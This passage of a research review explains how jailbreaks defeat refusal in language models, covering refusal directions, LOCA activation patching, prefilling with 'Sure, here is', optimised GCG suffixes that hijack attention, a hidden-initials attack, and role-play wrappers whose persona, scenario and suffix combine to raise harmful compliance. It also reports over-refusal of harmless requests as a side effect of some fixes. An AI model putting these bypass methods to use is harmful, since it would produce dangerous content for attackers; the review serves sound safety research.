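The persona result fits disconnection, and the code disguise result fits concealment. The rewording result is harder to explain because the model complied even though the refusal direction stayed active. Chua and colleagues propose that suppressing either direction is enough to prevent a refusal. Alternatively, activity along the refusal direction at this layer may not reliably predict whether the model will refuse.

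In Llama 3.1 8B, the harm and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. Chua and colleagues found similar late-layer patterns in five model families. An experiment that measures only the middle layers could therefore miss a difference that is clear in later ones.

They also found that the model's representation of harm came back while it was writing its answer, even when the prompt had suppressed it. They interpret this as the model recognising what it is producing, but too late to change course. However, they derived the harm direction for answers by comparing harmful and harmless answers, so it might partly reflect the topic of the text, which would become easier to detect as the model wrote more harmful text.

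Two experiments suggest that this representation can affect behaviour. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) strengthened the harm direction while a small Qwen model continued answers from a compliant opening supplied by an attacker. This partly restored refusal. Chua and colleagues retrained models to activate the harm and refusal directions together, in both prompts and answers. The average success rate of jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But the training also included examples of explicit refusals, which may explain part of the improvement.

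For role-play prompts, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* identifies internal states that researchers can alter to change refusal and harmful compliance.

### Is there really a single refusal direction?

Arditi and colleagues' results suggested that refusal did not depend on one direction alone. After they permanently removed that direction from Llama 2 70B, the model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of 159 test requests without its standard system prompt but only 4.4% with it, so something in the model could still produce refusals when the prompt was present. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 72B, which gave harmful answers to 79.2% of requests without it and 78.0% with it.

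*Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole cones of directions that control refusal, rather than a single one. Any mixture of a cone's basic directions with positive weights is also in the cone, so two basic directions produce infinitely many others. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that two directions can look separate geometrically but still affect each other as the model processes them.

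Models refuse for different reasons, such as a safety policy, a missing ability or an unclear question. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that the directions differed. Those for safety and content-policy refusals were more similar to each other than to those for missing abilities or unclear questions. But adding or subtracting any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between answering requests the model should refuse and refusing requests it should answer. The paper attributes this to a core that all the categories share, and says additional features affect the style of each refusal.

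Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. A wrapper that hides the harm in a request about hacking might therefore fail with one about violence. A wrapper that acts on what the refusal directions have in common should work for more kinds of request, which would help to explain universal jailbreaks.

### LOCA: explaining one jailbreak at a time

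If mechanisms differ between jailbreaks, an average over many prompts can hide what happened in any one of them. Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, searches for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt. It requires a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that the model answered. LOCA then uses activation patching to copy small parts of the model's activations from the refused run into the answered one.

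LOCA describes these pieces with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large collection. Many of the directions have a recognisable theme, such as requests for computer code. LOCA can change one theme at one token without changing the rest of the hidden state. The method has four steps.

1. **Match the tokens.** The template tokens are the same in both prompts, so they match one to one. The instructions usually have different lengths, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens from the original until the lengths agree. If the original has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 100, each original token serves as the match for 10 jailbreak tokens.

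2. **Estimate the effect of each possible patch.** Trying every direction at every token would take too long, so LOCA uses gradients. For token i and direction v, the estimate is

   d(i, v) = [∇D · v] × [(h_original − h_jailbreak) · v]

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's predictions for the first output token differ between the two prompts. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The first bracket is how quickly D changes as the jailbreak's hidden state moves along v, and the second is how far the patch would move that state.

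3. **Apply the best patch.** LOCA chooses the most negative estimate and replaces that part of the jailbreak's hidden state with the matching part from the original.

4. **Recalculate and repeat.** One patch can change the effect of the next, so LOCA computes all the estimates again before choosing another.

Suppose one patch would move the hidden state by 2 units, and each unit lowers D by 0.5, so the estimated change in D is −1. A second patch would move it along a direction that lowers D by 3 per unit, but the two prompts differ by only 0.1 along that direction, so the estimated change is −0.3. LOCA would choose the first patch.

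Kumar and Ahuja took their test prompts from a collection of 10,800 jailbreaks made with 35 methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal with 6 to 8 patches on average in the early layers. Gemma 3 27B needed about 9, Qwen3 8B about 10 and Gemma 2 2B about 12. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the same task, often failed even after 20 patches. Both averaged gradients over all tokens and chose all their patches at once. LOCA also performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja gave it the same limitations.

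In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly chose to patch tokens from the user's instruction, with no clear preference for words or punctuation. By the middle layers, it mostly chose template tokens and punctuation. This fits both Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal is represented at the template tokens and the experiments with alarming words, where the shared effect on refusal became dominant only towards the end of the prompt. The model seems to gather information from the request's words and then store what matters for refusal at tokens with little meaning of their own.

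Kumar and Ahuja applied LOCA to a prompt that told Llama it was in a privileged developer mode and asked how to obtain firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 were enough to make Llama refuse. The first patch, at a template token that introduces the assistant's answer, strengthened a direction that becomes active after harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark in the prompt, weakened a direction associated with requests for code. They conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a refusal-related concept and also made the request resemble a harmless one about programming.

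On this reading, a single prompt worked through both disconnection and concealment. But the first direction could instead represent the harm itself, in which case both patches would be undoing concealment. The description "active after harmful requests" is consistent with both readings.

LOCA can find changes that restore refusal even when nobody understands what they mean. The same prompt needed five patches at layer 3, and they were much harder to interpret. One direction had no clear theme, and another was associated with text about chemical companies. The last patch strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misunderstood that direction.

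### What the LOCA patches establish

LOCA's patches are enough to change the model's response, but other sets might work equally well. LOCA chooses the best available patch at each step, so it can miss a smaller set. The figure of about six changes therefore describes how easily refusal can be restored, and the jailbreak itself may have altered many more things.

To check the matching step, Kumar and Ahuja matched instruction tokens at random, and LOCA worked about as well. They suggest that most tokens in the original request carry a similar safety signal, so it hardly matters which one LOCA copies. If so, a patch at the word "fabricating" may just insert a general signal that the prompt is harmful or that the model should refuse, rather than restore anything the model had lost about that word.

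LOCA also counts refusal as restored when the first output token matches the first token of the original refusal, but a response that starts this way may not be a refusal. In a patching experiment in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), some patches made the model begin with "I'm", as in "I'm sorry", but continue with something like "happy". Some jailbreaks also lead the model to begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. In 10% of the eligible pairs for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma 2, the original refusal and the jailbroken answer already began with the same word, so LOCA had little to restore.

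Kumar and Ahuja used an automatic judge to assess Llama's complete answers to 50 prompts, and LOCA again beat the earlier methods. But they assessed the answers after applying all 20 patches, so the result doesn't show that six patches were enough to make the whole answer safe.

### Attribution graphs of 30 jailbreak attempts

LOCA identifies individual changes but doesn't show how they influence one another. An attribution graph is meant to show this. Its points are internal features, and its links are the estimated influence of each feature on later ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* built such graphs of Llama 2 7B for 30 pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmless prompt, such as a question about cooking, and a jailbreak attempt.

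The study counted the features that weakened or disappeared in the jailbreak attempt and called this safety suppression. It also measured path rerouting, the average relative change in the strength of the harmless prompt's 20 strongest paths. Only 4 of the 30 attempts succeeded.

| Measure | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Path rerouting | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| Overall difference between graphs | 0.21 | 0.264 |
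| New features | 0.16 | 0.389 |
| Safety suppression | −0.13 | 0.503 |

The paper concludes that successful jailbreaks bypass the model's safety features while leaving them active. That would be a form of disconnection, but the evidence for it is very weak.

With 30 pairs, a correlation must be about 0.36 or stronger to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link with suppression. A correlation based on four successes can also change a lot if one of them is unusual. The rerouting result is only just significant after a standard correction for testing four measures, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

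A more basic problem with the comparison is also that the "clean" prompt in each pair was a different, harmless request that the model would normally answer, so there was no reason to expect its safety features to be active. If a prompt about cakes becomes one about bombs, the features that disappear may be about baking, and the paper makes this point about one of its own examples. Comparing a refused harmful request with a successful jailbreak of the same request, as LOCA does, would be a much better test of whether safety features had been suppressed.

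The rerouting result did not hold up well. The main analysis covered only the first six layers. When the researchers extended it to the first 16, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. They attribute this to poor reconstructions of the model's computation in some of the added layers, but they also report that the reconstructions for two of the original six layers captured only 21% and 44% of the variation. In 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, the rerouting score was always zero because the two graphs had no paths in common.

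The researchers also tried to restore refusal in the four successful jailbreaks by removing the three strongest new features from each, but failed all four times. They suggest that the jailbreaks spread their effect over many features. However, they chose features by how active they were, and a very active feature may have little influence on the answer. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025) found that changing components chosen for their causal effect reliably altered safety behaviour in three models, one from the Llama 2 family. LOCA also chooses patches by their estimated effect, which may be why a handful of patches can succeed where removing the three most active new features did not.

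## Why do the first words of the answer matter so much?

A model that refuses a harmful request will often answer it if someone has already written "Sure, here is" at the start of its reply. Those words don't mention a weapon, drug or crime, so they can't be the source of the harmful content. Researchers call this technique prefilling. It requires the ability to write part of the model's reply. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some companies' interfaces have also allowed it.

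### What safety training changes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which had no safety training. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Safety training had made the models unlikely to begin a harmful answer but had little effect on how they would continue one.

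This matters because each token depends on those before it:

P(harmful answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Suppose the cooking assistant begins its reply to a pancake request with "Sure" once in a thousand runs, but gives the recipe in 90% of the replies that begin that way. The chance of a recipe is 0.09%, so the assistant looks safe. If someone else writes the "Sure", the chance rises to 90%.

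Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 almost never gave harmful answers without this help. They also tested a version of the model with extra training:

| Tokens supplied | Harmful answers, original Llama 2 | Harmful answers after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
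| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Most of the harmful effect came from the first five tokens. Even with 40 tokens, 43% of the original model's answers were not harmful, so either its safety training still had some effect later in the answer, or the model sometimes failed to continue the answer for other reasons.

The first words can also reduce harmful answers. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only to 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Nobody had trained these models to refuse, but they had learned from ordinary text that such an apology isn't followed by a set of instructions.

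Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training doesn't reach past the opening of an answer. First, people who write example refusals don't begin with a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. Second, in reinforcement learning, developers score answers the model writes, and a model that consistently opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening it could learn to recover from.

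For the extra training, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 of the missing examples, in which a refusal follows a harmful request, often after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The result suggests that shallow safety comes from how developers train models and can be avoided. The training also helped, though less, against optimised strings, whose success rate on the same requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

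More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a new, staged training method with a standard one in three models. On average, the staged method suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one did, and models trained with it resisted prefilling better.

### One token of refusal

If the first words matter this much, making a model start its answers the way it starts refusals should protect it. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found that every refusal they collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 began with "I". They then made each of four smaller open models start every answer with a token taken from that model's own refusals, usually "I".

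In Vicuna 7B, forcing the answer to begin with "I" lowered the success rate of optimised strings from 98% to 0%. For a method that embeds the request in a scenario, the rate fell only from 100% to 46%. "I" can begin a helpful answer as well as a refusal, so forcing it may be less effective when the prompt disguises what the user wants. The forced token also made models perform worse on harmless requests. Gemma 2 9B refused 20.8% of the safe XSTest questions, up from 12%, and Qwen2.5 7B solved 63% of a set of programming problems, down from 72%.

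"I" is the natural way to begin "I can't help with that", and a model with much deeper safety training could begin its refusals the same way. Gu and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the shared "I" as a sign that even advanced models compress their safety decisions into one token.

### Answers begun for the model

Kwon studied prefilling from the inside, using "Sure, here is" as the opening. These are the refusal rates for harmful requests:

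| Model | Ordinary request | With the opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium 14B | 100% | 15% |

The two largest models were the most resistant, but they still answered most of the requests. Kwon also examined 48 answers without refusals from the smallest Qwen model and found coherent harmful content in 45.

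The first four models clearly represented the requests as harmful at the end of the prompt. The opening of the answer could not have changed this, because it comes after the prompt, and a language model's hidden state at one token depends only on that token and earlier ones. Concealment therefore can't explain these cases, which are very clear examples of disconnection.

To find where the refusal is lost, Kwon added the harm direction to the smallest Qwen model's hidden states at different positions. The test covered the supplied words and the next 18 tokens:

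| Where Kwon added the direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| A single token at the start | 9% |

The first half includes the supplied words and about seven of the model's own tokens. In a related test, adding the direction only to the model's own tokens restored refusal at most 3% of the time, so the supplied words are essential. The second half still falls within the first sentence or two of a normal answer, so the experiment doesn't show what a similar change would do several paragraphs in.

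A larger change worked better. Kwon took the average difference between the model's hidden states when it refused and when it complied, and added it to the hidden states early in new answers. The model then refused 74% of the time, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The difference between refusing and complying evidently involves more than the harm direction.

### Is it a defeated safeguard or ordinary continuation?

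The opening might suppress something that safety training built, or it might work as the beginning of any text does, by making a matching continuation likely. Kwon distinguished these explanations by preventing the early tokens of the answer from attending to the supplied words. In the smallest Qwen model, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

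Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base model, which has no safety training to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, with no change in the control. A 7B base model gave similar results. The opening therefore seems to work mainly because the model continues the text it is given, and safety training affects what the model does once the opening stops working. The chat model then tends to refuse, while the base model writes something less coherent or less relevant to the request.

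A model's decision to refuse normally takes effect in the opening words of its answer, so someone who writes those words for the model can override the safeguard without switching it off.

When the opening is less committal, the harmfulness of the request still partly predicts whether the model refuses. Kwon began the model's responses to 70 harmful requests with "I understand you're asking", which could lead to either a refusal or an answer. The model refused 41 and answered 29. A refused request had a higher harm score than an answered one in 63% to 72% of comparisons, depending on the layer. The length of the request and the number of alarming words in it predicted the outcome no better than chance.

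Information about harm also remains available deep into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The hidden states at these tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than those at the answer's last token, and the distinction became clearer as the answer went on. This fits the earlier finding that models store information about refusal at template tokens. These tokens don't normally appear in the middle of an answer, so the model may never use its information about harm there.

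### A small test of intent

Most of the requests in these experiments are openly harmful. Kwon also tried 24 requests whose harmfulness depends on the user's purpose, such as how to get into a locked phone. Kwon tested each one alone, with an innocent reason (the user has forgotten the passcode) and with a bad one (the phone belongs to an ex-partner). The smallest Qwen model refused 62% of the requests alone, 33% of those with an innocent reason and 71% of those with a bad one.

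When Kwon supplied the compliant opening, the model answered all 15 of the bare requests it had refused. The opening can therefore overcome a refusal based on a guess about purpose as well as one based on explicit harm. The model's internal reading of the user's intent stayed the same, but as with harm, it could not have changed. Kwon calls the test exploratory. It used a single small model that was not very good at identifying intent, since it refused a third of the innocent versions.

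### Why reasoning models start with "Okay"

Some models produce a compliant-sounding opening on their own. Yang and colleagues compared three reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families, measuring activity along directions associated with refusal. This activity was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read harmful requests. At the first token of the answer, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped in the reasoning models. The drop was far larger in some pairs than in others, and the 8B reasoning model also showed a drop for harmless requests.

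When Yang and colleagues forced the 8B model to begin its answers with the word "Safety", its rate of harmful answers fell from 37% to 4%. The same change lowered the 7B model's rate from 49% to 20%. Longer phrases about safety were not consistently better.

They also trained an artificial token to make the models safer and compared two places to put it. At the end of the prompt, just before the answer, it lowered the 8B model's rate to 2%. With a token trained the same way for the beginning of the prompt, the rate was 42%, slightly higher than with no token.

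To find out why these models start with "Okay", Yang and colleagues used integrated gradients to score how much each word of the request contributed to the model choosing "Okay" over "Sorry". For a request to write a detailed tutorial on making a weapon, words like "write", "detailed" and "tutorial", along with a line break, accounted for most of the total score, and the name of the weapon for much less. Across a set of harmful requests, when the model gave a harmful answer, the highest-scoring task word scored about 3.5 times as high as the highest-scoring dangerous word.

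This suggests that the form of a request can start an answer almost regardless of its subject. But when the model eventually refused, the ratio was nearly as high, at about 3.3. "Okay" opens both kinds of response, so explaining why the model says "Okay" doesn't fully explain why it complies. Task words also outscored dangerous words by about two to one in the ordinary chat models, even though the researchers were scoring those models' preference for "Sorry". Part of the ratio may arise because a request usually contains more task words than dangerous ones, giving task words more chances to produce a high maximum.

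The reasoning models seem to have been sensitive to the first dangerous word but even more sensitive to the instruction. In Yang and colleagues' results, that word ranked higher among all the words for the reasoning models than for the chat models. This casts doubt on their claim that the focus on the task effectively makes the model insensitive to the harmful subject.

### The same opening after a line break

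The meaning of an opening word can't be all that matters, because punctuation and spacing can reverse its effect. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested different openings on the base model Olmo-3-7B, using the XSTest questions:

| Opening supplied | Refusals of unsafe questions | Refusals of safe questions | Harmful responses to unsafe questions |
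|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "Okay," after a space | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| "Okay," after a full stop and two line breaks | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| "Sure," after line breaks | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |

After a space and "Okay", the model often went straight into an answer. After the line breaks, it usually began by discussing the request, and if the question was unsafe, it often identified the problem. After the apology, it refused almost everything, including harmless questions.

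Wang and colleagues trace such effects to the training data. In one stage of Olmo's training, 83% of the artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then raised the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 2.4% to 37.2%. An opening word can evidently get its effect from the kind of text that followed it in training, regardless of what the word means.

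That experiment concerned mathematics, so it is only indirect evidence that the same explanation applies to refusal. The benefit of "Okay" after line breaks appeared only in Olmo. In two Qwen3 base models, the same opening made refusals of unsafe questions less common. A list of safe and unsafe openings would therefore have to be different for each model.

### Strings that look meaningless

Most users of a chatbot can't write the start of its answer, but they can add text to the prompt that makes a compliant start more likely. One well-known method, GCG, uses an algorithm to search for a string of tokens that raises the probability of an opening like "Sure, here's how to". The string usually looks like gibberish.

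In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 jailbreak suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, optimising each on a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

To find the route by which the string affects the answer, the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention to the string from the template tokens just before the answer. The model then almost always refused. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the string to the opening words of the answer, only occasionally caused a refusal.

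Besides producing the word "Sure", the string must change something at the template tokens that continues to matter after the answer has begun. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by supplying a compliant opening themselves and blocking the same route again. For most strings, more than 60% of the previously successful jailbreaks still failed.

They measured the string's influence there with a dominance score. The attention layer adds a list of numbers to the hidden state at the last template token, and this list is the sum of contributions from all earlier tokens. The score for one part of the prompt is

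D(part) = (contribution of part · total) / ‖total‖²

If the string contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The string then scores 12/16 = 0.75 and the request scores 4/16 = 0.25. The parts' scores always sum to one.

The optimised strings scored about 1.5 times as high as other added text, including handwritten instructions to cooperate. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of the total, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Strings that worked on more requests also had higher scores. Arditi and colleagues had seen attention move from the request to the string in one case, and these results extend this to many strings.

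The experiments are strong evidence that the string interferes with how the model prepares to answer. Weakening the string's influence inside the model at least halved the success rate, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. But most of the detailed experiments used one small model. The handwritten prompts also had much lower dominance scores, so a role-play prompt probably works differently.

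The jailbreak string leaves the request with little influence at the last template token, where refusal normally starts. The model can still answer because the request remains in the prompt, and every later token of the answer can draw on it directly.

### A word hidden in initials

Anthropic examined a different case in 2025 on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put them together and answer immediately. The model assembled the word only by writing it out, not internally before it began to answer, and by then it had already started to comply.

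The prompt first conceals the forbidden word by never presenting it as a single unit. Once the model writes the word out, the attack resembles prefilling, except that the model has written the opening itself.

A follow-up on the same site used a harmless question about how to detect a bomb. Claude refused the plain question, as if the user had asked about making one, but fully answered the version with the hidden word. When the researchers suppressed the internal features for saying "bomb", activity in those for saying "making" fell to 1% of its original level, and the model's refusal changed to an unrelated topic. When they instead suppressed the features for refusing, the model correctly described the topic as bomb detection. The visible word thus contributed to a refusal that misrepresented the question. Disguising a request can get it past refusal without making the model misunderstand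 what the user wants.

### The request still supplies the content

"Sure, here is" can begin an answer about anything, and the same optimised string can work on hundreds of requests. The subject of the answer depends on the request. Even the hidden-word prompt gives the model the letters it needs to identify the subject.

A more specific opening can still influence the content of the answer. Kwon gave the smallest Qwen model the same kind of harmful requests but began its answers with "Sure, here is a poem about". The model almost never refused, but it continued with a different kind of text, and none of its answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% of those that began with "Sure, here is".

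The longer openings in Qi and colleagues' experiment also came from real harmful answers, so they may have given the model some of the content as well as a compliant start. This can't account for most of the result, because five tokens produced a 42% rate of harmful answers and another 35 tokens raised it by only 15 percentage points. None of these experiments on harmful requests explain how a model comes to produce harmful material that nobody requested.

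## Which parts of a jailbreak wrapper do the work?

A role-play prompt usually gives the model a role, places the request in a story and sets rules for the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much each part contributes, alone and in combination.

### Eight versions of each prompt

The researchers wrote four wrappers, in which the model plays a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a member of a team that simulates attacks, or a historian of security breaches. Each wrapper has a persona, a scenario and a suffix. The suffix comes after the request and sets the task, the rules and the form of the answer. It is written in ordinary language, unlike the optimised strings that other researchers call suffixes.

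Including or leaving out each of the three parts gives eight versions of a prompt, from the bare request to the complete wrapper. The researchers combined every version with 457 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Another language model then labelled each answer as a refusal, as harmful compliance or as something else, such as a safe discussion or off-topic text. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The last column shows harmful compliance as a share of the answers that weren't refusals.

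| Parts around the request | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Other | Harmful share of non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | 8.1% | 63% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% | 9.0% | 66% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | 16.7% | 54% |
| Suffix | 64.6% | 26.4% | 9.0% | 75% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 25.8% | 66% |
| Persona and suffix | 40.3% | 50.9% | 8.8% | 85% |
| Scenario and suffix | 23.7% | 65.8% | 10.5% | 86% |
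| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 15.4% | 84% |

The averages combine very different results from the benchmarks. The complete wrapper raised harmful compliance from 2% to 89% on AdvBench, and from 26% to 71% on HarmBench, where the models already answered many of the bare requests. The researchers also tested a newer model, Qwen3 14B, whose harmful compliance rose from 0% to 97% on AdvBench. With its reasoning mode on, it still gave harmful answers to 91% of the wrapped requests.

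The suffix seems to affect what the models write as well as whether they answer. With it, 75% to 86% of the non-refusals were harmful, compared with 54% to 66% without it. Part of this gap could arise because the models refused different requests in different versions. But two versions had almost the same refusal rate, and the version with the scenario and suffix produced harmful compliance 15 percentage points more often than the version with the persona and scenario. Some of the suffixes ask for a step-by-step breakdown, which may explain why the answers were more usable. In the two-factor equation, the suffix probably raises both the content factor and the compliance factor.

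The wrappers may also add harmful content. When the scenario and suffix of the simulated-attack wrapper surrounded harmless requests, the judge labelled 31% of Llama's answers harmful. This wrapper includes a description of an adversary and an instruction to provide attack techniques, so Llama may have written about an attack even when the request was harmless. The researchers couldn't tell whether the answers were actually harmful, contained ambiguous material about defence, or were safe but mislabelled.

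### Weak alone, strong together

The same results show how much harmful compliance rose when the researchers added one part to different versions of the prompt:

| Part added | To the bare request | With one other part present | With both others present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +3.7 points | +31.2 (scenario), +24.5 (suffix) | +14.4 |
| Scenario | +5.4 | +32.9 (persona), +39.4 (suffix) | +29.3 |
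| Suffix | +12.5 | +33.3 (persona), +46.5 (scenario) | +29.7 |

Together, the persona and the scenario raised harmful compliance by 37 points, about four times the sum of their separate effects, so testing each part by itself would have made both look nearly harmless. Shapley values would divide the complete wrapper's 66-point increase into about 15 points for the persona, 24 for the scenario and 27 for the suffix, but the persona's effect ranged from 4 to 31 points depending on what else the prompt contained.

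This pattern might be explained by a threshold, where each part pushes the model towards answering but the model answers only past a certain point. One part would then rarely be enough, two would often be, and a third would have fewer refusals left to overcome. In the four-model average, which includes Qwen3, the scenario and suffix together added 35 points more than the sum of their separate effects when there was no persona, but 9 points less than the sum when there was one.

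These results depend on uncertain labels. The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain, and it had labelled most of those as harmful. The researchers recalculated the effects as if the labels for every uncertain answer and every answer in the "other" category were wrong in the least favourable way. The effect of adding the scenario to the suffix would fall from 38 points to 10, and that of adding the suffix to the scenario from 54 to 18. Both would still be positive, but the extra effect of the combination could disappear. It is unlikely that all the errors would lean the same way, but no independent human review established how accurate the labels were.

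Each part also combines several elements. The suffix, for example, contains a task, rules and output instructions, so the experiment can't show which of these matters most. A small follow-up with Llama tested different wordings of the scenario. Llama refused every request when the scenario asked for instructions for carrying out an activity, but 53% to 81% of its answers were harmful when the scenario asked for an analysis or assessment of the same activity. The test used only 32 requests, which the researchers had selected using earlier results, so the exact rates may not generalise. But it suggests that calling the task "analysis" can strongly affect whether the model complies, even when the answer contains the same kind of harmful detail.

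### The safety relay

The researchers had written a harmless counterpart for each harmful request. To find out what the wrappers change inside the models, they averaged the hidden states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. The result shows how differently the models represent the two kinds of request. They measured it at the words of the request and at the template tokens that introduce the answer.

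They use the term "safety relay" for the proposed link by which this contrast leads to a refusal. To measure how much of the contrast survives inside a wrapper, they calculated

retention = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

where r is the contrast for bare requests and δ is the contrast for wrapped ones. A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that nothing is left along that direction. For example, if r is (4, 0) and δ is (0.4, 1), the score is 1.6/16 = 0.1.

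The researchers call this score "harmfulness retention" at the request and "refusal transfer" at the start of the answer. These are the AdvBench results for the last quarter of the layers:

| Model | Harmfulness retention, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
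| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | No cases |

When a wrapper prevented a refusal, most of the contrast remained at the request, but little remained where the answer begins. The same pattern appeared on HarmBench and with role-play prompts that the researchers generated automatically. This fits disconnection, in which the model still detects the harm but that detection no longer leads to a refusal.

The high scores at the request are weaker evidence than they look. The suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the hidden states there. Harmful and harmless requests also contain different words, so their hidden states at those words should differ in almost any context.

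The low scores at the start of the answer could also be due to the text the two prompts share. A long wrapper gives them far more text in common, which might make their final hidden states more alike whether or not the wrapper affects refusal. Comparing requests inside the same wrapper helps to address this. In all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper that allowed the comparison, refusal transfer was higher when the model still refused than when it did not. Some of those combinations had only a few refusals, but the difference remained when the researchers used only wrappers with at least 20 refusals.

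### Restoring refusal

The researchers then changed the hidden states at the start of the answer without changing the prompt. In a test they call repair, they added back the missing contrast:

h′ = h + α(r − δ)

where α sets the strength. With the best settings, Llama refused 100% of the requests that the wrappers had got it to answer. Gemma refused 76% to 100%, depending on the wrapper and benchmark, and Qwen2.5 refused 71% to 100%. In Qwen3, repair raised refusal by at least 99 points for two of the wrappers on AdvBench but by only 0.2 points for the military one.

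These figures are probably too optimistic. The researchers tried many layers and strengths and reported the best. They also tested the contrast on the same requests they used to calculate it. They describe this part of the work as exploratory.

They also tried the opposite change on bare requests by subtracting the part of the hidden state along r. At the best settings, the first three models stopped refusing 55% to 97% of the requests they had refused. But these settings used strengths from 2 to 3, and any strength above 1 reverses that part of the hidden state instead of removing it. The result shows that r can control refusal, but it doesn't show that ordinary refusals depend on r to the same extent.

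In a more careful test, the researchers calculated the changes from one set of requests and applied them to another. They shifted the hidden states of prompts with a scenario and suffix towards the average for prompts without the scenario. This lowered harmful compliance by 55 points in Llama, 72 in Gemma, 37 in Qwen2.5 and 13 in Qwen3. The same procedure for the suffix lowered it by 29, 33, 11 and 35 points. When the prompt also had a persona, the effects were less consistent and sometimes close to zero.

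Undoing the scenario's effect also made some models refuse more harmless requests. These refusals rose by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma, so much of the apparent gain in safety came from making the models refuse more in general.

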